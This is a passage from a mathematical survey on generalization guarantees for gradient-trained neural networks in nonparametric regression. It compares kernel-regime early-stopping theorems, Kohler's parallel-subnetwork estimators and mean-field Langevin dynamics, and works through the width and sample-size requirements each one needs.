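For $r=\gamma=1/2$ and $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, training should stop after about 100 steps. This corresponds to $\lambda=1/100$, at which the kernel method fits about 10 coefficients. The noise contributes an error of $10/1{,}000=1/100$, and the squared bias $\lambda^{2r}$ is also $1/100$. The width is of order $10^{10}$.

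A rate also holds for rougher targets, with $2r+\gamma\le1$. A kernel that satisfies the capacity condition for some $\gamma$ also satisfies it for every larger value up to 1, so one can raise $\gamma$ until $2r+\gamma$ just exceeds 1. For $r=1/8$ and $\gamma=1/2$, this gives a rate close to $n^{-1/4}$, which is slower than the minimax rate $n^{-1/3}$.

Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen observation per step, attains the same rate. The gap to the kernel has $(\eta t)^5$ in place of $(\eta t)^4$, plus a term of order $\eta\log t$ from the noise in single gradients. The step size therefore has to shrink with $n$. In the example it is about 1/100, with 10,000 steps. This takes 10 passes over the data, compared with 100 for full gradient descent, but the width rises to order $10^{12}$.

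### What the width means for practical networks

With two hidden layers of $10^{10}$ neurons, the matrix between them has $10^{20}$ entries and takes up about 400 exabytes at four bytes each, so nobody could build such a network. For a realistic width of 10,000, the bound on the squared gap is 10,000 at $\eta t=100$, which is useless for responses between $-1$ and 1. The bound is below 1/100 only when $\eta t$ is at most about 3. So for a practical network, the theorem covers the first few steps of gradient descent, but not the hundred steps that the statistical argument requires.

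The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which is about $3\times10^{12}$ observations for $r=\gamma=1/2$ and 90% confidence. Its guarantee therefore does not cover the example with $n=1{,}000$, which only illustrates the exponents.

These numbers probably reflect the proof more than the behaviour of networks. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues trained networks of width 64 to 512 on five-dimensional inputs and a quadratic target. As the width grew, the gap to the kernel shrank and the test error approached that of the kernel method. The target was easy, but the widths were far smaller than the theory requires.

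Similar results hold for shallow networks. Atsushi Nitanda and Taiji Suzuki proved the first such result in 2021, for averaged stochastic gradient descent that uses each observation once. According to Zhou and colleagues, this method attains the rate $n^{-2r/(2r+\gamma)}$ for $r$ between 1/2 and 1, with a network width exponential in $n$. Averaging the iterates causes saturation above $r = 1$. The deep-network theorem uses the last iterate and has no upper limit on $r$.

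Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, restate their earlier theorem, which needs far fewer neurons. For shallow networks with smooth activations and $r\ge1/2$, a width of order $n^{2r/(2r+\gamma)}$ is enough, up to logarithms and a dimension factor. In the example, this order gives 100 neurons, or about 600 weights when $d=4$, so the order in $n$ alone does not require over-parameterisation.

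The difference has two causes. First, if the target lies in the kernel's Hilbert space, the weights need to move only a distance comparable to the target's norm, and the shallow analysis bounds this distance by a multiple of $\log t$ instead of $\sqrt{\eta t}$. Second, the shallow analysis compares the network with its own random kernel and does not require that kernel to be uniformly close to its limit. Zhou and colleagues could not use this second technique because the gradient features of a deep network depend on one another across layers.

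### Shallow ReLU networks and general input distributions

Hu and colleagues' theorem for penalised training assumes that the inputs are uniform on a sphere. Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, assume instead that the inputs are bounded and have a density. They train the inner weights and biases of a shallow ReLU network, and the target has bounded norm in the NTK's Hilbert space, so $r=1/2$.

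Without a known input distribution, the eigenvalues have no known rate of decay. The theorem therefore uses the critical radius $\varepsilon_n$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\sum_j\min\Big(\frac{\mu_j}{\varepsilon^2},1\Big)\le\varepsilon^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the noise variance. The left side is the noise error from fitting the coefficients with eigenvalues above roughly $\varepsilon^2$, and the right side is the order of the squared bias at that point. With a constant step size, about $1/\varepsilon_n^2$ steps give an L2 error of order $\varepsilon_n^2$. For $\mu_j=j^{-2}$, $s=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the critical value $\varepsilon_n^2$ is about 0.016, which corresponds to 63 steps.

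If the eigenvalues are of order $j^{-1/\gamma}$, then $\varepsilon_n^2$ is of order $n^{-1/(1+\gamma)}$, which is the general rate at $r=1/2$. For any eigenvalues, the sum above is at most $\sum_j\mu_j/\varepsilon^2$, so $\varepsilon_n^2$ is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ for every distribution on the bounded input space.

One can estimate the stopping time by replacing $\mu_j$ with the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by $n$. This uses the inputs and the noise variance but not the responses, so the estimated time is the same however smooth the target is. Again ignoring constants, with $\gamma=1/2$ and a million observations, stopping at this time gives an error of about 0.0001 even for a target with $r=1$, where stopping earlier would give 0.000016.

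The required width is of order $d^{5/2}/\varepsilon_n^{25}$. This is enormous, although Yang and Li point out that earlier theorems for deep ReLU networks need a width of order $n^{24}$. Here are the requirements for $r=\gamma=1/2$ and $n=1{,}000$, without constants, logarithms or factors for dimension and depth:

| Theorem | Network | Training | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | shallow, smooth | averaged stochastic descent | exponential in $n$ |
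| Yang and Li | shallow, ReLU | gradient descent | $10^{25}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep, smooth | stochastic descent | $10^{12}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep, smooth | gradient descent | $10^{10}$ |
| Nguyen and Mücke | shallow, smooth | gradient descent | 100 |

### Preconditioned descent

In a second paper, *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Yang and Li (2024) multiply every gradient by a fixed matrix, called a preconditioner, which they compute from $N$ additional inputs without responses. Training then behaves like gradient descent with a smoother kernel, whose eigenvalues are $\mu_j^{2r}$ for a chosen $r\ge3/2$.

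A target that satisfies the source condition with exponent $r$ belongs to the Hilbert space of this new kernel. The capacity exponent of the new kernel is $\gamma/(2r)$, so the rate for functions in its Hilbert space is

$$n^{-1/(1+\gamma/(2r))}=n^{-2r/(2r+\gamma)}.$$

Plain gradient descent already achieves this rate on the same targets because it does not saturate. The rate is faster than in results for $r=1/2$ only because the class of targets is smaller. Yang and Li acknowledge that, for the same class of targets, preconditioning removes only a logarithmic factor from the bound.

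The preconditioner raises the eigenvalues to a higher power, which slows training because they are below 1. The number of steps rises from $n^{1/(2r+\gamma)}$ to $n^{2r/(2r+\gamma)}$. For uniform inputs on the sphere with $d=5$, $r=3/2$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is about 230 steps instead of 6. The theorem also requires around 3 billion additional inputs, ignoring constants, and the user has to choose $r$ before building the preconditioner.

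The later attention network in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* reduces the width to order $d/\varepsilon_n^6$, up to a logarithm, even though both layers are trained. If $\varepsilon_n^2=1/100$, that is $d$ million neurons. Its fixed attention matrix depends on a similar sample of additional inputs, and the theorem assumes $r\ge5/2$.

### Classical rates for the ReLU kernel

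The source condition becomes an ordinary smoothness condition once the kernel's Hilbert space is known. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) show in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that this space is the Sobolev space of order $(d+1)/2$ on $[0,1]^d$ for ReLU networks with biases and at least two hidden layers.

The sphere result from earlier explains this order. With a bias, each neuron acts on the extended input $(x,1)$. Apart from an added constant, the kernel is the product of the lengths of two extended inputs and a function of the angle between them. The directions of the extended inputs form a patch of the sphere in $d+1$ dimensions, and on that sphere the ReLU kernel's space has order $(d+1)/2$. The lengths are smooth functions of $x$, so they do not change this order. Biases remove the restriction on odd functions because the patch contains no pair of opposite points.

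The translation from Sobolev smoothness $p$ then gives

$$r=\frac{p}{d+1},\qquad \gamma=\frac{d}{d+1},\qquad 2r+\gamma=\frac{2p+d}{d+1}.$$

Substituting these values into the general results yields

$$\text{stopping time } n^{(d+1)/(2p+d)},\qquad \text{L2 error } n^{-2p/(2p+d)}.$$

Hou and colleagues prove that early stopping attains the classical minimax rate when $p>d/2$, the input density is bounded above and below, and sufficiently wide networks are trained by gradient flow. Ignoring constants, for $d=4$, $p=2.5$ and $n=1{,}000$, training stops at time 46 and the error is about 0.022.

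The condition $p>d/2$ guarantees that the target is bounded, but it excludes $p=2$ in 40 dimensions. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* assumes boundedness directly and, according to Yang and Li, covers every $r$ above $1/(2d+2)$, which corresponds to $p>1/2$, with slightly different assumptions on the inputs. Hou and colleagues set no upper limit on $p$. However, when $p$ is well above $(d+1)/2$, the source condition may also constrain the target at the edges of the cube, as the earlier example of a smooth function on $[0,1]$ with the wrong slope at one end suggests.

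The guarantee for wide ReLU networks is weak. The bound on the largest gap between the network and the kernel over all inputs falls like $m^{-1/12}$ in the width $m$, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many neurons. For smooth activations, halving it takes only four times as many.

Hou and colleagues also computed the exact kernel dynamics on one-dimensional and five-dimensional synthetic data and on medical records of diabetes patients. In all three cases, the prediction error first fell and then rose as training continued.

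Early stopping is also more robust to changes in the test inputs than the spiky interpolants described earlier. Suppose someone can move each test input by up to $\varepsilon$ before prediction. The error bound for the stopped network grows only by order $\varepsilon^{2\min(1,p)}$. For a spiky kernel interpolant that is consistent in the usual sense, the error is at least of order $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$ whenever $n\varepsilon^d$ goes to infinity, because about $n\varepsilon^d$ spikes are within reach of a typical input and the highest reflects an unusually large noise value.

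### Smooth activations have a different kernel

The formula $r=p/(d+1)$ does not apply to the networks of Zhou and colleagues. The logistic function has bounded derivatives of every order, so its kernel is infinitely smooth. For uniform inputs on the sphere, the eigenvalues of such a kernel fall faster than any power of $j$. A source condition with any $r>0$ then requires the target's coefficients to fall faster than any power too, so the target must be infinitely smooth.

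A target with only two derivatives satisfies no source condition for this kernel, so the theorem gives no rate for it. The assumption $r=1/2$ in the worked example is thus much stronger for a logistic network than for a ReLU network. The assumption $\gamma=1/2$ is not a problem, since $\gamma$ can always be larger than necessary. The estimator should still be consistent without a source condition, because the comparison between network and kernel does not use one and the bias of early stopping vanishes for every target in the span of the eigenfunctions.

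Even this span can be too small. The hyperbolic tangent is odd, so a tanh network without biases satisfies $f_W(-x)=-f_W(x)$ and can never learn the product $x_1x_2$. Logistic networks with two or more hidden layers avoid this problem.

### Choosing the stopping time from the data

The best stopping time $n^{1/(2r+\gamma)}$ depends on the target's smoothness, which is unknown in practice. Holding back data for validation leaves fewer observations for training. Nguyen and Mücke propose a rule that needs neither a validation set nor knowledge of $r$ and $\gamma$.

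The starting point is the discrepancy principle, an old idea from numerical analysis, which stops training when the average squared residual falls to the noise variance, because only noise is then left to fit. But the average squared noise is random. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and $n=1{,}000$, it fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/n}\approx0.045$, which is larger than the error of 0.01 that the estimator could reach.

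Smoothing reduces these fluctuations. Let $\hat\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by $n$, and let $u_i(t)$ be the component of the residual vector in the $i$-th eigenvector's direction after $t$ steps. By step $T$, gradient descent fits a share

$$w_i(T)=1-(1-\eta\hat\mu_i)^T$$

of that component. The smoothed residual $\frac1n\sum_iw_i(T)\,u_i(t)^2$ therefore counts mainly the directions that matter up to step $T$. If only noise remained, it would average $s^2N(T)/n$, where $N(T)=\sum_iw_i(T)$ is the number of coefficients fitted by step $T$. With $N(T)=10$, the fluctuation falls to at most 0.0045.

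Alain Celisse and Martin Wahl used this test in 2021 with a single value of $T$, which can end training too early in two ways. If $T$ is too small, the test overlooks directions that still contain signal. If $T$ is too large, the threshold is so high that the remaining signal stays below it. Nguyen and Mücke therefore stop at the first $t$ for which

$$\frac1n\sum_iw_i(T)\,u_i(t)^2\ \le\ \frac{c\,s^2}{n}\max\{N(T),\log\log n\}$$

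holds at every $T=t,\,et,\,e^2t,\dots$ up to $n$. At $t=100$ and $n=1{,}000$, these values are 100, 272 and 739.

The full procedure for a shallow network also chooses the width:

1. Take the next width $m$ from the list $e,e^2,e^3,\dots$, rounded down and no larger than $n$.
2. Draw the initial weights, compute the eigenvalues of the resulting NTK matrix, and run kernel gradient descent to find the stopping step $\tau$, with a cap at $m$. The kernel stands in for the network here because it is faster to evaluate.
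3. Accept this width if $\tau<m$ and $c'\log^8n/m\le N(\tau)/n$. Otherwise return to the first step.
4. Train a network of the accepted width for $\tau$ steps.

The inequality in the third step keeps the finite-width error below the noise error. The theorem states that, with probability as close to one as desired, the trained network has an L2 error of order $n^{-2r/(2r+\gamma)}$ for every $r\ge1/2$, without a logarithmic factor in $n$. It assumes a smooth activation, light-tailed noise of known variance, and a lower bound on the capacity sum that matches the upper bound. Nguyen and Mücke cite earlier work showing that an estimated variance can replace the true one.

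The rule may not be fully automatic, because the constants $c$ and $c'$ may depend on $r$ and $\gamma$. Nguyen and Mücke conjecture that both can equal 1, at least for their kernel version of the rule. For networks, $c'=1$ is impractical because neither $N(\tau)$ nor $m$ can exceed $n$, so the third step can only succeed if $\log^8n\le n$, which requires about 200 billion observations. At $n=1{,}000$, $\log^8n$ is about 5 million.

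The simulations drop the logarithmic factor and use a Gaussian kernel with random features, which approximate the kernel by a finite sum, much as a finite network approximates its NTK. One data set has 1,000 observations with three inputs, a linear target and noise of variance 1, and the results are averages over 200 repetitions. The other contains real measurements of concrete strength. On both, Celisse and Wahl's rule tended to stop too early and varied more between repetitions, while the new rule corrected this and took much less computing time. The selected number of features was somewhat larger than necessary. Nguyen and Mücke trained no neural networks, so the rule remains untested at practical widths.

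## Gradient descent on many small networks in parallel

The logistic networks in the previous section need an infinitely smooth target because their initial weights have the same scale at every sample size $n$. A group around Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak lets that scale grow with $n$. Their theorems about trained logistic networks then hold under ordinary Hölder smoothness and assume nothing about a kernel, but the estimator consists of a very large number of small networks.

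### The estimator

The estimator is a weighted sum of $M$ subnetworks,

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}a_k\,g_k(x),$$

where each $g_k$ is a fully connected logistic network with $L$ hidden layers of width $m_0$. The subnetworks share no weights. The output weights $a_k$ start at zero and the inner weights at random values. Gradient descent on the empirical squared error then trains all weights together, and the final estimate cuts off predictions beyond a multiple of $\log n$. Kohler and Krzyżak's inconsistent interpolating estimator has the same layout, so the layout alone does not prevent overfitting.

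### Cells found by chance

Kohler and Krzyżak (2022) penalised the output weights and proved a rate close to $n^{-1/(1+d)}$, which is the minimax rate only for $p=1/2$. In the same year, Drews and Kohler proved that penalised estimators of this kind are universally consistent. *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Drews and Kohler, 2023) then removed the penalty from both results.

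The proof uses subnetworks that detect whether an input lies in a particular cell of a grid. Two steep neurons per coordinate test whether the input is above the cell's lower edge and below its upper edge. A neuron in the next layer is active only if all $2d$ tests succeed, and any further layers pass the result on. A weighted sum of such subnetworks is a histogram. With enough subnetworks, some start close to the required weights by chance, so gradient descent only needs to find their output weights. Drews and Kohler call this representation guessing, as opposed to representation learning.

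The case $p=1/2$ is also special because of how the construction behaves near cell edges. Neighbouring detectors can both be off or both be on there, so the error can be as large as the target. If the cells have side $1/K$, a well-placed grid keeps the share of inputs near an edge to order $1/K$. The squared approximation error is then of order $1/K$, however smooth the target is. Noise adds about $K^d/n$, and balancing the two terms gives $K=n^{1/(1+d)}$ and the rate $n^{-1/(1+d)}$. For a target with $p=1/2$, the edge errors don't worsen the rate, because the target's squared variation within a cell is already of order $1/K$.

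Without a penalty, Drews and Kohler set the step size to $\eta=1/t$, so that $\eta t=1$. Let $F$ be the empirical squared error, and let $u$ be the output weights that turn the initial subnetworks into a good histogram. They show that

$$F(\text{trained network})\le F(\text{good histogram})+\tfrac12\|u\|^2,$$

apart from terms for the movement of the inner weights and the finite number of steps. The term $\|u\|^2/2$ has the form of a ridge penalty, although the objective contains none. In general its factor is $1/(2\eta t)$, which matches the earlier correspondence between training time and $\lambda$. Spreading each cell's output weight over $N$ identical detectors divides $\|u\|^2$ by $N$, so with enough copies this term vanishes.

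The resulting estimator is consistent for every distribution with bounded inputs and finite response variance. The target need not be smooth, because the proof first approximates it by a Lipschitz function, then fixes $K$ and lets $n$ grow. For $1/2\le p\le1$ and responses with Gaussian-type tails, the L2 error is of order $n^{-1/(1+d)+\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon>0$.

For $d=4$ and $p=1$ this is about $n^{-1/5}$, while the minimax rate is $n^{-1/3}$. Drews and Kohler suspect that the gap comes from their proof and not from the estimator, but it seems to come from the estimator's initial weights. Their range of about $n^{1/(1+d)}$ lets the subnetworks distinguish about $n^{d/(1+d)}$ cells. If training fits all of these cells, noise alone contributes an error of order $n^{-1/(1+d)}$. A faster rate would probably require a smaller initial range.

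### The theorem for general smoothness

Kohler extended the result to every $p\ge1/2$ in 2025. Inputs are bounded, and $\mathbf E\,e^{cY^2}$ is finite for some $c>0$. As before, $q$ is the largest whole number below $p$. The estimator has these settings, up to constants:

- Each subnetwork has $L=\lceil\log_2(q+d)\rceil+1$ hidden layers of width $m_0=2\lceil(2p+d)^2\rceil$.
- The output weights start at zero. First-layer weights are uniform between $\pm n^{1/(2p+d)}\log n$, and the other inner weights are uniform on a fixed interval.
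- The step size is $\eta=1/(nM^3)$, and the number of steps is $t=M^3/\log n$.
- $M$ grows like some power of $n$, and faster than $n^{4m_0(m_0+1)(L-1)+m_0(4d+6)+6}$.

The expected L2 error is then of order

$$n^{-\frac{2p}{2p+d}+\epsilon}$$

for any $\epsilon>0$, which is the minimax rate up to an arbitrarily small power of $n$. Unlike the condition $p>d/2$ in Hou and colleagues' theorem, the smoothness threshold does not rise with dimension.

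The main new ingredient is a better approximation, which makes errors at cell edges harmless. Kohler starts from one Taylor polynomial and adds a correction at each grid point, which switches on there and stays on for all larger coordinates. In one dimension, the correction is the difference between the Taylor polynomials of neighbouring cells, which is only of order $K^{-p}$ near the edge. Switching it on gradually instead of abruptly therefore adds an error of at most that order.

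Take the target $f^*(x)=x$ on $[0,1]$ with ten cells and constant polynomials. In a histogram, a failed detector near 0.9 causes an error of about 0.9. In the new construction, each switch adds 0.1, so a late switch causes an error of about 0.1.

### A good network near the random start

The approximating network has about $K^d$ pieces, with $K=n^{1/(2p+d)}$. Its inner weights lie within the initialisation ranges, but its output weights can be as large as $K^{q+d}$, and training starts the output weights at zero. Kohler again repeats each piece $N$ times and divides its output weights by $N$.

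For $p=2$ and $d=4$, the proof uses $N=n^{3.5}$ copies, or about $n^4$ subnetworks in total. Each has an output weight of at most about $n^{-2.875}$, so the squared output weights add up to $n^{-1.75}$. The printed proof gives order $n^{-2}$ for every dimension, which is slightly too small here, but this doesn't affect the rate. All other subnetworks keep an output weight of zero, so they contribute nothing whatever their inner weights are.

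The inner weights of the $n^4$ useful subnetworks must also be close to their initial values. This requires enough random draws, which determines how large $M$ must be.

### Descent on a convex approximation

Kohler handles the non-convex empirical error by replacing the network at each step with its linear approximation around the current weights. The squared error of this linear model is convex and has the same gradient at the current weights as the network's error. A gradient step on the network's error is therefore also a gradient step on a convex function, although that function changes from step to step.

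Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights and $\theta^*$ those of the good network. The standard analysis of convex descent adds up the decrease in squared distance to $\theta^*$ over all steps, which gives

$$F(\theta_t)\le F(\theta^*)+\frac{\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2}{2\eta t}+\text{an error of order }\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

Since $\eta t$ is of order $1/(n\log n)$, the middle term in the example is about $n\log n\cdot n^{-1.75}=n^{-0.75}\log n$, which is below the target rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The argument shows only that training does about as well as one good network near the start, not that it finds a global minimum. It also does not involve the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix, which determined the required width in some of the kernel proofs.

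### What replaces the penalty

Kohler attributes the absence of overfitting to the weights staying bounded during training. By the same argument as for early stopping, they move a total distance of at most $\sqrt{2\eta t\,F(\theta_0)}$, which here is of order $1/\sqrt n$. This bound alone is a weak restriction, because output weights with Euclidean norm $1/\sqrt n$ can still add up to a function as large as $\sqrt{M/n}$, and $M$ is very large.

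The initial range of the first-layer weights does most of the work. Let $A$ bound those weights and $C$ the sum of the absolute output weights. Every derivative of order $k$ of the network is then at most a constant times $CA^k$. To approximate the network within $\delta$ by polynomials of degree $k-1$, one needs about

$$A^d\Big(\frac C\delta\Big)^{d/k}$$

cubes. The logistic function has bounded derivatives of every order, so $k$ can be as large as one likes. If $C$ is at most a power of $n$, the second factor becomes an arbitrarily small power of $n$, which is where the $\epsilon$ in the rate comes from. About $A^d=n^{d/(2p+d)}$ cubes remain, up to logarithms, and dividing by $n$ gives the estimation error $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$.

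The initial range acts as a bandwidth. Its reciprocal, $n^{-1/(2p+d)}$, is, up to a logarithmic factor, the best distance for local averaging in Stone's theorem. To fit noise on a much finer scale, the network would need output weights larger than any power of $n$, and gradient descent can't produce these in a polynomial number of steps. For $p=2$, $d=4$ and a million observations, the range corresponds to about 1,000 cells and a noise error of 0.001. Assuming $p=1$ instead would give larger initial weights, about 10,000 cells and a noise error of 0.01. Choosing the range therefore requires knowing the target's smoothness, even without a penalty.

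The argument is also very wasteful. With the theorem's $M$ for $p=2$ and $d=4$, keeping the second factor below $n^{0.01}$ requires derivatives of order 80 million. The polynomial on each cube then has about $10^{30}$ coefficients. Whatever $k$ one chooses, this bound on the estimation error stays above 1 until there are around $10^{60}$ observations.

### The number of subnetworks

For $p=2$ and $d=4$, each subnetwork has four hidden layers of width 128 and about 50,000 inner weights. The proof requires all of these weights to start within about $n^{-4}$ of their intended values. A random subnetwork satisfies this with probability roughly $n^{-4\times50{,}000}$, so $M$ must be larger than $n^{200{,}000}$.

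The earlier theorems need far fewer subnetworks because a cell detector still works if its weights are off by as much as $\log n$. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data by over-parametrized deep neural networks*, reduce the number of steps. They use the fact that subnetworks without shared weights do not interact in the second derivatives, so the error of the linear approximation does not grow with $M$. Their theorem also drops the condition $p\ge1/2$. Here are the requirements for $d=4$, ignoring constants, logarithms and $\epsilon$:

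| Result | Target | L2 rate | Subnetworks | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, 2023 | any | none | $n^{10}$ | $n^{15}$ |
| Rate, 2023 | $1/2\le p\le1$ | $n^{-1/5}$ | $n^{34}$ | $n^{51}$ |
| Rate, 2025 | $p=2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{200{,}966}$ | $n^{602{,}898}$ |
| Rate, 2026 | $p=2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{190{,}175}$ | $n^{285{,}263}$ |

These numbers are formally polynomial in $n$, but at $n=1{,}000$ the number of subnetworks in the 2025 theorem has more than 600,000 digits.

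A further objection is that this is not a standard deep network. Viewed as a single network of width $Mm_0$, it has only one in $M$ of the possible connections between hidden layers. Kohler calls the topology special. The proof depends on this topology because each subnetwork must be a separate random guess. Zhou and colleagues' theorem on early stopping covers an ordinary fully connected network with far fewer neurons, but it measures smoothness through the network's kernel.

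### Training only the output weights

Kohler remarks that the same rate holds if the inner weights keep their initial values and gradient descent changes only the output weights. He indicates how to combine existing arguments into a proof but does not write it out. The claim is plausible because the good network already lies close to the random starting point. Kohler and colleagues later describe the finding that learning the inner weights is not important as an interesting by-product of this work.

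With fixed inner weights, the estimator is a random feature method. The training problem is convex, and apart from the final cut-off, the predictions are linear in the responses. Parhi and Nowak's lower bound for linear methods should therefore apply, so the estimator cannot match the penalised shallow network on targets of bounded variation norm.

Kohler presents the theorem as explaining why over-parameterised networks do not overfit and why gradient descent finds good ones. For this estimator, it does explain both. But practitioners train the hidden layers because doing so usually helps, and a bound that is the same with frozen hidden layers can't explain that benefit. I don't think the finding shows that learned features are unimportant in general. Even local polynomials attain the minimax rate on a Hölder class, so learned features cannot improve the rate there, and any advantage has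 to appear on targets with more structure.

### Lower-dimensional structure and dependent data

One such structure is an interaction model, in which the target is a sum of functions that each depend on at most $d^*$ of the $d$ inputs. Drews and Kohler give every set of $d^*$ inputs its own block of parallel subnetworks and train all blocks together. For $1/2\le p\le1$, the rate improves to $n^{-1/(1+d^*)+\epsilon}$. With $d=40$ and $d^*=2$ there are 780 blocks, and at a million observations the rate is 0.01 instead of 0.71, ignoring constants and $\epsilon$. Kohler expects an extension to $n^{-2p/(2p+d^*)+\epsilon}$ for larger $p$ to be easy. The user need not know which pairs of inputs interact but must know that pairs are enough, because the reduction in dimension is built into the architecture rather than learned in training.

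Kohler and colleagues prove the rate $n^{-2p/(2p+d^*)+\epsilon}$ under a different structural assumption, that the inputs lie on a $d^*$-dimensional surface within the $d$-dimensional space. Only the cubes that meet the surface count towards complexity, and their number grows like $A^{d^*}$. The estimator hardly changes. The range of the initial first-layer weights becomes $n^{1/(2p+d^*)}$ up to a logarithmic factor, and this range determines $M$ and the training schedule. This supports the view that the initial range is the real regulariser, though the user now has to know $d^*$ as well as $p$ to set it.

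The same theorem allows dependent observations, such as a time series, if the dependence between the past and an observation $s$ steps later falls exponentially in $s$. The proof divides the sample into about $(\log n)^2$ interleaved groups. At $n=1{,}000$, every 48th observation goes into the same group, giving 48 groups of about 21. Observations within a group are far enough apart that independent copies can replace them with negligible error. Each group then behaves like an independent sample of size $n/(\log n)^2$, and the factor $n^\epsilon$ absorbs the loss.

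The results for gradient descent on parallel networks do not yet cover compositions of simpler functions, for which Schmidt-Hieber's least-squares networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. Kohler lists this case as an open problem. According to Kohler and colleagues, nobody has shown, even for independent data, that gradient descent attains the faster rates for such targets without a network size or number of steps that grows exponentially with the sample size.

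## Noisy gradient descent on networks whose features change

None of the guarantees for gradient descent discussed so far relies on learned features, although for some targets estimators with fixed features need far more data than those that learn them. Proofs that allow the features to change during training mainly cover shallow networks of infinite width, and they assume that noise is added to gradient descent so that it can reach a global minimum.

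### A problem with two informative coordinates

The separation by Wei and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses inputs with $d$ coordinates of which only two matter. Inputs with label $+1$ start with $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and inputs with label $-1$ start with $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. All four cases are equally likely, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU neurons reproduce the label exactly:

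$$y=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(-x_1)-\sigma(x_2)-\sigma(-x_2).$$

The upper bound for networks depends on the margin, which is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the sample when the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The squared weights in this formula sum to 8, so each weight must be divided by $\sqrt8$. This divides the output by 8, so a margin of 1/8 is possible in any dimension. Wei and colleagues prove that as weight decay goes to zero, the global minimiser of the regularised logistic loss attains the largest possible margin. A standard bound then limits its classification error to the order of the input length divided by the product of the margin and $\sqrt n$. The inputs have length $\sqrt{d-1}$, so the error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

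For the NTK, when $n\le d^2$, the error stays above a positive constant with high probability for every combination of the kernel functions at the sample inputs. The proof shows that all such combinations rely heavily on uninformative random features. The threshold is plausible because the label on these inputs equals $x_1^2-x_2^2$, which is uncorrelated with every linear function. A kernel that treats all directions alike therefore effectively has to estimate a coefficient for each of the $d(d+1)/2$ products $x_ix_j$. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the network's error bound is 0.1, ignoring constants, while the kernel's error is still above a positive constant.

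The labels contain no noise. The result describes how the required sample size grows with $d$. For fixed $d$, the kernel also learns this distribution with enough samples. Wei and colleagues extend the separation to a squared error capped at 1.

They also trained a shallow network on 200 points in 20 dimensions, with labels from a network of 10 neurons. Weight decay improved the test accuracy and the margin. Without weight decay, few neurons changed the set of inputs at which they were active, so the network stayed in the kernel regime.

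### Re-initialising a few neurons

Wei and colleagues also ask whether training can reach the global minimiser. They describe an infinitely wide network by the distribution $\nu_t$ of its neurons' weights at time $t$, and change gradient descent to

$$\frac{\partial\nu_t}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(\nu_tv_t)+\delta\,(U-\nu_t).$$

Here $v_t$ is the velocity that ordinary gradient descent gives each neuron, and $U$ is the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. The last term continually replaces a small share $\delta$ of the neurons with new random ones.

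The proof uses the convexity of the objective in the distribution $\nu$, although the objective is not convex in the weights. If $\nu_t$ is not optimal, either ordinary gradient descent lowers the objective quickly, or adding neurons in some direction would lower it. The random replacements always put a few neurons near that direction. A neuron's output and its penalty both scale with the square of its weights, so neurons there grow exponentially and soon affect the objective, even if there are very few of them. Training brings the objective within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum in time of order $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, multiplied by a polynomial in $n$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the initial gap.

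The infinite width is essential here because the share $\delta$ is so small. It is about $e^{-d\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, with a further polynomial factor in the exponent. Even without that factor, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ give $\delta=10^{-20}$, so a finite network would need about $10^{20}$ neurons to replace one per unit of time.

Wei and colleagues conclude that an infinitely wide network can learn their distribution in polynomial time. But their theorem requires differentiable neurons, which excludes the ReLU network in the separation, and a loss with bounded slope, which excludes the squared error. If the theorem covered ReLU networks and the squared error, it would provide a training method for Yang and Zhou's penalised estimator at infinite width.

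### Mean-field Langevin dynamics

A more widely studied method adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. The network is an average over neurons,

$$f_\nu(x)=\int h(\theta,x)\,d\nu(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights of one neuron and $h(\theta,x)$ is its output. At width $m$ the integral becomes $\frac1m\sum_kh(\theta_k,x)$. The kernel regime has a factor $1/\sqrt m$ instead. With $1/m$, each neuron has so little influence that typical neurons must move a distance that does not shrink with width, and the features change.

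The objective before adding noise is

$$F(\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|Y_i-f_\nu(X_i)|^2+\lambda'\int\|\theta\|^2d\nu(\theta),$$

where $\lambda'$ is the strength of weight decay. Mixing two distributions half and half averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is at most the average squared error. This is why $F$ is convex in $\nu$. Adding a little mass at $\theta$ changes $F$ at the rate

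$$V_\nu(\theta)=-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(Y_i-f_\nu(X_i)\big)h(\theta,X_i)+\lambda'\|\theta\|^2,$$

up to a constant. Each training step moves every neuron down the slope of this function and adds noise:

$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k-\eta\nabla V_\nu(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2\lambda\eta}\;\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a standard normal vector. On its own, the noise spreads the neurons out like diffusing heat, which raises the entropy of their distribution. In the limit of infinite width and small steps, training therefore descends the objective

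$$F(\nu)+\lambda\int\nu(\theta)\log\nu(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

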